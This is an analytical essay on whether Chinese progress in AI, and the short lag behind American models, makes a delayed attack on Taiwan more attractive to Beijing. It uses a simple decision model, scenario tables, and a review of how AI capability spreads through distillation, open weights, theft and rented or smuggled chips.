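# Does China's progress in AI give Beijing a reason to wait on Taiwan?

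## Taiwan, AI chips and the two opposing arguments

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. The Chinese government in Beijing regards the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), including nearly all of those that American AI developers depend on. Analysts disagree about how the AI competition between the United States and China affects the risk of war. Some fear that China will attack before an American lead in AI becomes permanent. Others expect China to wait, because Chinese companies have so far reproduced American advances within months and may eventually catch up.

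### The dispute over Taiwan

The dispute dates from the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the defeated Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan, and the Communist Party founded the People's Republic on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed the island, but its leaders treat unification as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), argues that this aim is much older than the AI competition and does not depend on any economic benefit from the island.

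Washington does not formally recognise Taiwan, but US law obliges it to help the island defend itself, mainly through arms sales, and it stays deliberately ambiguous about whether American forces would fight, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). An $11 billion arms package from the end of 2025 is in progress, while another worth $14 billion remains stalled.

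China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted. The law sets no deadline and does not define when those possibilities are exhausted, so the timing is largely up to the leadership. But a declaration of independence by Taipei could push Beijing into a war it would have preferred to postpone.

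Invasion is the most ambitious military option. The Taiwan Strait is about 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and the island is mountainous, with a densely populated western coast that would complicate large landings. In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard ships would stop and inspect merchant vessels bound for Taiwan, and Beijing would present this as ordinary policing of its own waters. A blockade would go further, with the navy and air force closing ports and airspace, which other governments could treat as an act of war. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so either measure could do great damage without a landing. In 2024 China practised for more than one of these options, rehearsing strikes on sea and land targets, strikes on US forces in the Pacific and the closing of key ports, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported from the Pentagon's annual assessment.

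Much of the public discussion focuses on 2027, the centenary of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly set out a modernisation goal for that year in October 2020, according to the news agency ANI. The Pentagon interprets the goal, in a passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal, as requiring the PLA to be able by then to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, offset American power in nuclear and other strategic fields, and deter other countries in the region.

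The 2027 date is a target for military capability, not a decision to attack, though commentators have often confused the two. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress of a threat to Taiwan within six years, a period soon called the "Davidson window". In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027, and many people took this for an invasion plan. The US intelligence community rejected that reading in March 2026, judging that China does not plan to invade in 2027, has no fixed timeline for unification, and knows that a landing would carry a high risk of failure (Liang 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*).

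According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, confirmed in October 2026 that American forces are still preparing for 2027. He added that the year is a deadline for readiness, not a forecast of war. Preparing is reasonable because leaders can change their intentions much faster than they can build a fleet.

### AI models and the chips behind them

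A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running vast amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and then need more chips to run the finished model for users. Compute is the computing power available for training and running models, and it depends on the number and quality of a developer's chips. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A fast follower is a country or company that lets others make a breakthrough first and then reproduces it quickly and cheaply. The lag is the time this takes, measured in months from a leading American model to a Chinese model that matches it.

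American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC, which has specialised in this work since 1987, is by far the most advanced foundry. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years of practice to run well, so few rivals have kept up.

Suppliers have clustered in Taiwan. Hsiao notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there. OpenAI turned to TSMC for its first in-house AI chip. President Donald Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. But because of shortages of labour and water, Hsiao doubts that the new American factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

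Export controls are the American government's main tool for keeping this hardware from China. Some restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips, and others restrict sales of the machines and parts Chinese companies could use to make such chips themselves. The controls also limit what TSMC, in Taiwan, may make for Chinese customers, because it uses American equipment and software.

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. A war would damage China's economy because Chinese manufacturers buy Taiwanese chips, and the United States and its allies have a strong reason to defend the island because they need the chips too. Export controls have weakened the deterrent to Beijing, which has less to lose from the destruction of factories whose best chips it cannot buy. Chinese regulators are also weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba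 from using foreign foundries for their advanced chips, which Hsiao takes as a sign that China expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. American dependence on Taiwanese chips has grown, giving Washington more reason to defend the island. But a blockade would therefore badly hurt American AI developers, which an adversary might count as a gain.

### From the first chip controls to the Shenzhen meeting

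- October 2022: The United States restricts China's ability to buy high-end AI chips and to manufacture them. A year later it closes loopholes in the rules and adds products and countries, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described at the time.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download and run it. R1 roughly matches OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Nvidia loses nearly $600 billion of market value in one day.
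- January 2026: Washington loosens the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case, where they had previously presumed refusal. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. For more powerful chips the presumption of refusal stays.
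- May 2026: Trump visits Beijing. Chinese state media report that Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it. The White House publishes a fact sheet that leaves Taiwan out, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* points out. The two governments also agree on the importance of AI safety measures.
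- July 2026: The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, and the apparent narrowing of the gap unsettles Washington and Wall Street.
- 24 September 2026: Xi visits Washington. The two sides agree to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Xi and Trump meet again, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. On the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a rule against a common way round the chip controls, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in data centres abroad. Data centres that serve such customers must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

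Neither of the autumn meetings settled anything on Taiwan. In September, Xi urged Trump to keep "opposing" Taiwan independence. Trump did not say that he opposed it, and neither government mentioned the island in its closing summary, David Sacks writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The wording matters a good deal to both governments because the United States can leave the outcome to Beijing and Taipei if it merely does not support independence, but opposing it would mean joining Beijing in ruling it out.

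Trump and Xi have discussed AI safety but not their countries' rivalry over AI. Sacks saw no breakthrough in September. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. They expect to meet again in Miami in December. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks, AI and Taiwan are separate items and nothing Xi said connects them, so the account provides no evidence that AI shapes Beijing's timing.

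### Act early, or wait

The argument for acting early assumes that the American lead will grow. If American developers reach AGI first and use it to speed up AI research and weapons development, China may never catch up, and a war that it has some chance of winning in the late 2020s could be hopeless ten years later. Strategists call this a closing window. On this view, Beijing should act while its forces can still compete, and would gain a further advantage by interrupting chip supplies to American developers.

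The argument for waiting depends on China's lag in AI staying short or shrinking. American companies pay for the breakthroughs, and Chinese companies reproduce them at lower cost. Hsiao writes that the American lead is hard to measure but generally believed to be months rather than years. If Chinese chips also improve, and the PLA turns AI and chips into military strength, Beijing gives up little by waiting and can expect better odds later. Attacking now would put those gains at risk for an operation that US intelligence believes Chinese officials consider very hard.

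The case for waiting is a chain of five claims:

1. Chinese developers can go on matching the leading American models after a short lag.
2. Chinese chips can replace the foreign ones that export controls keep out, in quality and in number.
3. AI will improve China's chances in a war over Taiwan, compared with those of Taiwan and the United States.
4. China's leaders believe all this.
5. The belief affects what they do about Taiwan.

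Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. China might match the best American models but have enough compute to run far fewer copies of them, because its engineers can learn training methods from published papers but can't obtain chip factories that way. Even with good models and plenty of chips, China might gain no advantage in the Strait if AI helps the defenders' drones and missiles as much as it helps an invasion fleet. Xi and the generals could also doubt their own industry's prospects more than outside observers do.

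The claim about policy can fail even if everything before it is true, because Beijing may be patient for reasons unrelated to AI. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, infers a long-term strategy of economic integration from the airport, railways and industrial parks being built in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and from subsidies for companies there that recruit young Taiwanese. Liu grants that this construction does not make war impossible. But if he is right about the strategy, China would probably be waiting anyway, and its progress in AI would be at most one more reason to wait.

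An argument that depends on five claims can be plausible at every step and still more likely than not to fail somewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five were true would then be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Leaders act on what they expect, which may turn out to be wrong. Beijing could hold back for years because it wrongly believed that its chipmakers were about to catch up, or attack because it wrongly believed that they never would. Whether waiting would benefit China depends on whether the claims about models, chips and military use are true, but those claims influence Beijing's decisions only through what its leaders believe about them. A run of disappointing results could change those beliefs quickly.

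## When waiting is worth more than attacking now

Countries that believe their position is improving often choose to wait, as Cheng, Rapp-Hooper and colleagues observe in *Is Time on China's Side?* (2026), a podcast about Taiwan. But expecting to become stronger is not a sufficient reason to wait, because the gain could be too small or come too late, or the chance to attack could disappear first. A small model helps weigh these possibilities.

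### A model with two dates

Suppose Beijing can attack Taiwan now or wait and decide again later. Every outcome has a value on the same scale, where continued peace is worth 0.

Attacking now = pV − C

Waiting = d[(1 − h) · max(p′V − C′, 0) − hL]

- V is the value Beijing places on controlling Taiwan.
- p is the chance that an attack now would succeed, and C is the cost of the war, which Beijing pays whether it wins or loses.
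- p′ and C′ are the same two quantities at the later date.
- h is the chance that the option to attack closes in the meantime, for instance because the United States has gained a military superiority that makes any attack hopeless.
- L is the loss Beijing suffers if that happens, such as having to give in to American demands.
- d discounts the future: a gain of 100 later is worth 100d today.

The "max" term means that Beijing will attack at the later date only if it then prefers war to peace. If war would be worth less than 0, Beijing keeps the peace and gets 0.

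The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose V is 100, p is 0.6 and C is 50. Attacking now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 50 = 10. Suppose also that Beijing expects progress in AI to raise its chance of success to 0.7 and reduce the cost of war to 45. A later attack would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 45 = 25. If d is 0.9 and L is 40, waiting is worth 0.9 × [25(1 − h) − 40h], or 22.5 − 58.5h. Waiting is better than attacking now as long as h is below about 21%.

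The closing-window argument applies if Beijing instead expects to fall behind. With p′ at 0.5 and C′ at 55, a later attack would be worth −5, so Beijing would not launch it. Waiting is then worth at most 0, and attacking now is better even if there is no risk of the option closing.

The result changes if an attack has poor odds today. With p at 0.4, attacking now is worth −10. Even if Beijing expects to do worse later, waiting is worth −36h, which is better than −10 as long as h is below about 28%. In that range, Beijing waits regardless of what it expects from AI. China's restraint so far is therefore no evidence that its leaders are optimistic about AI, because they would also wait if they thought a landing would probably fail.

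| Chance of success now | What Beijing expects later | h | Attack now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Improvement (p′ = 0.7, C′ = 45) | 10% | 10 | 16.7 | Wait |
| 0.6 | Improvement (p′ = 0.7, C′ = 45) | 30% | 10 | 5.0 | Attack |
| 0.6 | Decline (p′ = 0.5, C′ = 55) | 10% | 10 | −3.6 | Attack |
| 0.4 | Improvement (p′ = 0.7, C′ = 45) | 10% | −10 | 16.7 | Wait |
| 0.4 | Decline (p′ = 0.3, C′ = 55) | 10% | −10 | −3.6 | Wait |
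| 0.4 | Decline (p′ = 0.3, C′ = 55) | 40% | −10 | −14.4 | Attack |

In the last row, Beijing attacks even though it expects war to leave it worse off, because it expects waiting to be even worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

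### How much improvement, and how soon

If an attack is already worth making, keeping up in AI is not enough to justify waiting. When the odds of success and the cost of war stay the same, waiting is worth 9 − 45h, which is always less than the 10 from attacking now. With h at 10% and the cost of war still at 50, waiting is worth as much as attacking now only if Beijing expects its chance of success to rise from 60% to about 67%. Parity in AI models would justify waiting only if it led to a military improvement of roughly that size.

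The improvement also has to come fairly soon. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and better odds five years away, d falls to about 0.59. Waiting is then better only if h is below about 12% for the whole period, or roughly 2.6% a year. If the better odds are nine years away, attacking now is better even if h is zero. A very patient leadership would have a higher d and could wait longer.

The size of L also matters. If it falls from 40 to 10, Beijing can tolerate a 40% chance that the option closes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how Washington might reduce L by convincing rivals that the United States would not use a decisive AI advantage to trample them. It suggests that a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from preventive war.

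Nuclear weapons limit L too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-protected nuclear forces. If so, China could respond to American coercion over its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, however far behind it was in AI. But nuclear weapons would do less to preserve China's option of invading Taiwan, since an American lead in conventional weapons could still make a landing hopeless. Fearon's argument therefore supports a small L more strongly than a small h.

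### The beliefs that produce patience

A preventive attack is one that a country launches because it expects the balance of power to move against it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the development of AGI could lead to such attacks. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and work through three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, includes both findings.

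The second finding weakens the case for expecting an early Chinese attack. If China attacked Taiwan to stop the United States from reaching AGI first, it would be trying to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely kind of preventive war. In the other kind, the side that already has a weapon attacks to keep its rivals from getting it. For example, *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) describes how Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets in the early 19th century tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe think they did so partly to stop their neighbours from obtaining guns too.

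Burdette and Demelash use four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*:

1. the nature of the expected shift in the balance of power
2. how effective the available preventive strategies are
3. what those strategies cost
4. whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

In the model, the expected shift combines h with the difference between today's odds and costs and those at the later date. Effectiveness affects p, and C is the cost of the strategy. A leadership that thinks conflict is inevitable will give L a high value, because it expects the United States to use any advantage against it. The model doesn't fit Taiwan perfectly, because Burdette and Demelash are concerned with attacks meant to change who gets AGI, while Beijing wants Taiwan for its own sake and might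 attack with no thought of AI.

They find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. Leaders who believe the opposite are more likely to wait.

Clark summarises the argument that a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Mueller assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives. In that case, an American breakthrough would not immediately end Beijing's chance to attack, and Beijing could watch for the military effects before deciding. But slow change would also delay any improvement in China's own forces, which makes waiting less attractive.

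**A short-lived first-mover advantage.** Bas and Coe model two states that bargain while a new military technology spreads. In each period, a state without the technology has some chance of acquiring it. They assume that this chance is at least as high once the other state has succeeded, because the follower then knows that the technology works and can try to steal it. The leader's monopoly lasts four periods on average if the follower's chance is 25% per period, and twenty if it is 5%. In their model, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable, so easy copying reduces the motive for war.

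Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans win the race to AGI, expecting to be better at using the technology, and prioritize espionage to collect the results of American research. Under such a strategy, he writes, preventive action might seem counterproductive to Beijing. A fast follower that attacked the leader would interrupt the work it hoped to copy.

**Striking would gain Beijing little.** Even a leadership that feared an American AI monopoly would need to believe that force could prevent one. Mueller points out that crippling the extensive American AI industry would take more than a few limited strikes. A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, but American developers could go on training models with the chips already in their data centres while China fought. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason.

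Beijing also has less drastic ways to slow a rival than attacking Taiwan. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest one, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" and possible pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. China can therefore delay an attack on Taiwan while it steals research or sabotages American projects, though doing so could also start a crisis.

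Leaders who don't take AGI seriously may be patient too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction, and notes that this complacency may make preventive war less likely. Chinese leaders could therefore wait either because they expect to copy AGI quickly or because they don't expect AGI at all. Those who don't expect it might change their minds faster. According to the paper, leaders would be especially likely to be willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

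A state can also wait because it underestimates how quickly its rival will catch up. In 1946 the United States was the only nuclear power, and President Harry Truman knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. He did nothing to stop it, and the Soviets tested one in 1949. Bas and Coe attribute his inaction partly to the belief that the Soviets would need much longer to copy the bomb.

### Where waiting makes sense in the eight worlds

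Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman offer a way of sorting such beliefs about AI in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it be "bounded and jagged", with impressive but uneven abilities that level off for a long time?
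- Will it be easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using and spreading AI while it copies American advances?

The combinations make eight "worlds". Sullivan and Feldman designed them to test American policy, but they can also be used to test the case for delaying an attack on Taiwan. The last column of the table applies the model above to each world.

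| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Weak, because losing the race could be permanent |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Weakest, because the United States is alone at the frontier |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Good only if China gets through a dangerous interval |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | As in World 3, with a longer interval |
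| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Depends mostly on today's military odds |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Depends mostly on today's military odds |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Strong |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Strong |

Waiting makes the most sense in Worlds 7 and 8, where no country can keep a breakthrough to itself for long and no breakthrough is decisive, so h and L are both small. If an attack is worth making today, waiting is still worth more only if China's military odds improve later, but China risks little by waiting for them to improve.

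Easy copying is less reassuring when superintelligence is possible. Sullivan and Feldman warn that in World 3, letting others reach it first would create a "meaningful window of vulnerability", even if a short one. They are writing about the United States, but the same applies to China. In World 4, Washington could use a brief lead to block others from reaching the frontier, which would suddenly raise h for Beijing.

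A lag of the same number of months can also matter more as progress speeds up. If AI systems become twice as capable each year, on some suitable measure, a country six months behind has systems about 70% as capable as the leader's. If they become sixteen times as capable each year, the same lag leaves it with systems 25% as capable. China's record of staying within months of the leader is therefore only partly reassuring about a period when AI speeds up its own development.

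People who fear an early attack have Worlds 1 and 2 in mind. Sullivan and Feldman expect that in World 2 China would start racing "overnight" once the United States reached superintelligence, but by then catching up would be hard. In Worlds 5 and 6 China falls behind without suffering a sudden or total defeat. Such a gradual decline is a reason to attack before the odds get worse if an attack is already worth making today, but otherwise Beijing loses little by leaving things as they are.

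Whether China races or follows in AI affects the timing of any attack less than how hard it is to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman note that catching up may be easy in models but much harder in the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind them. The US government also affects how hard it is, through export controls. From Beijing's point of view, Washington can therefore make waiting unsafe even if it was safe before.

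Beijing doesn't know whether its position will improve or decline, and this uncertainty can itself be a reason to wait. In the first example, attacking now is worth 10. If improvement and decline are equally likely, Beijing's odds and costs will on average be the same later as they are now. But Beijing can attack if they improve and keep the peace if they worsen, so deciding later is worth the average of 25 and 0, which is 12.5, or 11.25 after discounting. That is slightly more than attacking now is worth, but a chance of only about 3% that the option closes is enough to remove the advantage.

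### Patience as postponement

A leadership that waits only because it expects better odds is postponing the war. In the first example, all the value of waiting comes from the attack Beijing expects to make later. Without that attack, waiting would be worth −36h, and Beijing would do better to fight now.

When the later date arrives and an attack is worth 25, Beijing must again choose between attacking and waiting. With h at 10%, another delay is worthwhile only if a still later attack would be worth more than about 35. A rise in the chance of success from 70% to 80%, with nothing else changed, would not quite be enough. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so improvements of this kind eventually run out.

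Where an attack isn't worth making today, Chinese progress in AI could make war more likely overall. If the chance of success is now 0.4, Beijing holds back even if it expects nothing from AI, so the prospect of progress doesn't make war any less likely in the first period. If AI then raises the chance of success to 0.7 and lowers the cost to 45, the value of attacking rises from −10 to 25, which gives Beijing a reason to attack in the second period.

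Fearon suggests that if a country that wants to change the territorial status quo gets AGI first, better targeting could help it seize territory. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that defenders would benefit more once both sides had AGI, so the danger may be greatest while only one side has it. RAND's summary of *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, lists two related dangers: AI might convince leaders that they have new opportunities for aggression, and it might lead them to expect to lose fewer lives and less equipment in a war. Burdette, Mueller and their colleagues nevertheless think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression and leaders usually try to manage crises.

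A stronger China might also get what it wants without fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that states tend to negotiate a settlement after a shift in power because war harms both sides, but the terms may be very bad for the side that has declined. If Beijing could expect 25 from a war, it would prefer any settlement worth more than that. It might then end its wait with an ultimatum, and Taipei might accept a settlement to avoid an invasion. The model leaves out this possibility, so it understates what Beijing could gain by waiting.

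Taiwan and the United States can anticipate this. Bas and Coe find that preventive war becomes more likely when states think a future war is more probable. If Washington and Taipei believe Beijing is only waiting for better odds, they have a reason to act first, most plausibly by arming the island faster and tightening controls on chips. Beijing would have to include those measures in h and p′, which makes waiting less attractive. But the same measures can also make a postponed attack permanently unattractive. If the later war would still cost Beijing 45, the defenders need to keep its chance of success below 45% at every later date when it might decide whether to attack.

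## How Chinese labs follow the leading AI models, and how far behind they are

The case for waiting begins with the claim that Chinese developers can keep matching American models after a short lag. On broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models were mostly four to eight months behind the best publicly available American models. Some popular rankings show a gap of only a month or two, while tests of hacking show a large one. The lag has stayed short because much of what goes into a frontier model spreads from company to company. But the US government and American developers can restrict several of the ways it spreads, and in November 2026 they tightened the restrictions on two of them.

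### How AI capability spreads

Training a frontier model takes methods, data, skilled people and compute. Each channel in the table brings a follower some of these.

| Channel | What it passes on | What it leaves behind | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods, and proof that they work | Failed experiments, compute | More secrecy at American companies |
| Open-weight models | A finished model to run and adapt | Training data, often much of the recipe | Developers keeping parameters private |
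| Distillation | Skill at the tasks in the collected answers | Broad knowledge, abilities of unreleased models | Account bans, usage limits, restricted release |
| Movement of staff | Know-how that nobody writes down | Code, data, chips | Higher pay elsewhere, visa and security rules |
| More efficient training | More ability from the same chips | A lasting lead, since rivals copy the methods | Too few chips for experiments |
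| Theft | Parameters, code or designs | The experience of developing them | Better security |
| Rented or smuggled chips | Compute | The ability to make chips | Customer checks, stricter enforcement |

Copying narrows the gap between two developers only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this test to developers with about a tenth of the frontier companies' compute. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, that tenfold difference remains.

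Research can help a follower just by showing that something is possible. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a lot for themselves. American developers also read Chinese papers and can learn from them.

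Staff movement probably favours the United States. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China doesn't depend on researchers coming back. DeepSeek's technical team appears to have trained almost entirely in China, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

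The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so publishing weights does more to spread abilities among Chinese developers than to bring American abilities to China. Rivals can run and adapt Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they can't repeat its training from the published files. NVIDIA's documentation for the model lists the size of the training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed.

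Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, probably helps followers most. After training on answers from DeepSeek's R1, a model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The smallest Qwen model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9%. Distilling R1 can take as little as 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude.

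A distilled model may do well on the tests its developer had in mind and worse on everything else. Distillation also can't replace all the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that teaches models to reason about many kinds of task. And a developer must be able to query a model to distil it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

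The practice is widespread in China. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which show Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Reuters notes that this could undercut the chip controls. In effect, Chinese developers benefit from compute that American companies paid for.

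Theft could save a follower even more, since a stolen copy of a model's parameters would work immediately on suitable chips. The cases CSIS describes are from the chip industry. When the American memory maker Micron accused Fujian Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, Jinhua sued Micron in its own home province for patent infringement, and the court ordered Micron to stop selling 26 products in China. American companies therefore can't expect much help from Chinese courts if someone steals a model, and have to rely on their own security.

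Smuggled and rented chips give Chinese labs compute directly. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information spoke to members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. To get through inspections, some smugglers gave other machines the serial numbers of servers they had already shipped. Chinese labs could legally rent chips in foreign data centres until Washington moved against the practice in November 2026. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need at least 12 if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

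### How a tenfold compute gap becomes a lag of months

A rough calculation shows how developers with so much less compute can be only months behind. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025 that the compute used for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year and that better methods were making it three times as effective each year. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about 13.8 a year. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, and that both countries' developers improve at this rate. Then

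lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(13.8)

A tenfold gap implies a lag of about 10.5 months. If distillation and other copying narrow the effective gap to threefold, the lag falls to about five months. If American data-centre construction widens the effective gap to thirtyfold, the lag rises to nearly 16 months.

The assumptions are crude, but they produce lags similar in size to the measured ones. They also imply that Chinese developers can stay the same number of months behind without narrowing the gap in compute, as long as their compute grows as fast as the Americans'. To shorten the lag, they need to increase their compute faster than the Americans do or copy more.

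### What DeepSeek did with R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. By mid-2022, before the first American export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. It also had engineers with long experience of getting more speed out of hardware.

DeepSeek's R1 reproduced OpenAI's approach to reasoning. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems step by step, and had shown that o1 did better when it had more time to work on a problem. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and detailed information about its training, and offered access at roughly 4% of o1's price, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group's analysis of American AI policy.

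DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for China to comply with the 2022 rules. Washington banned it a year later, after Nvidia had sold large numbers. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. That sum covers the final pretraining run but not the hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning or the cost of running the model for users. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China.

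CSIS considers DeepSeek's efficiency gains real because American researchers reproduced some of them. American companies had already discovered some of the techniques and kept them secret, but others were new. Epoch AI highlights two of DeepSeek's inventions. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power and scores several answers to the same question against each other. Many of DeepSeek's improvements also compensated for slow connections between chips, which supports its claim to have used H800s but doesn't rule out that it used banned chips as well.

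DeepSeek probably also trained on output from American models. Its early releases often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek may have improperly distilled its models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong. R1 therefore drew on a copied idea, original engineering, a large stock of American chips and probably some of a rival's output.

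Compute remained just as important after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users, most likely because it had too few chips to serve them. American companies could use DeepSeek's published methods with far more chips.

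### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3

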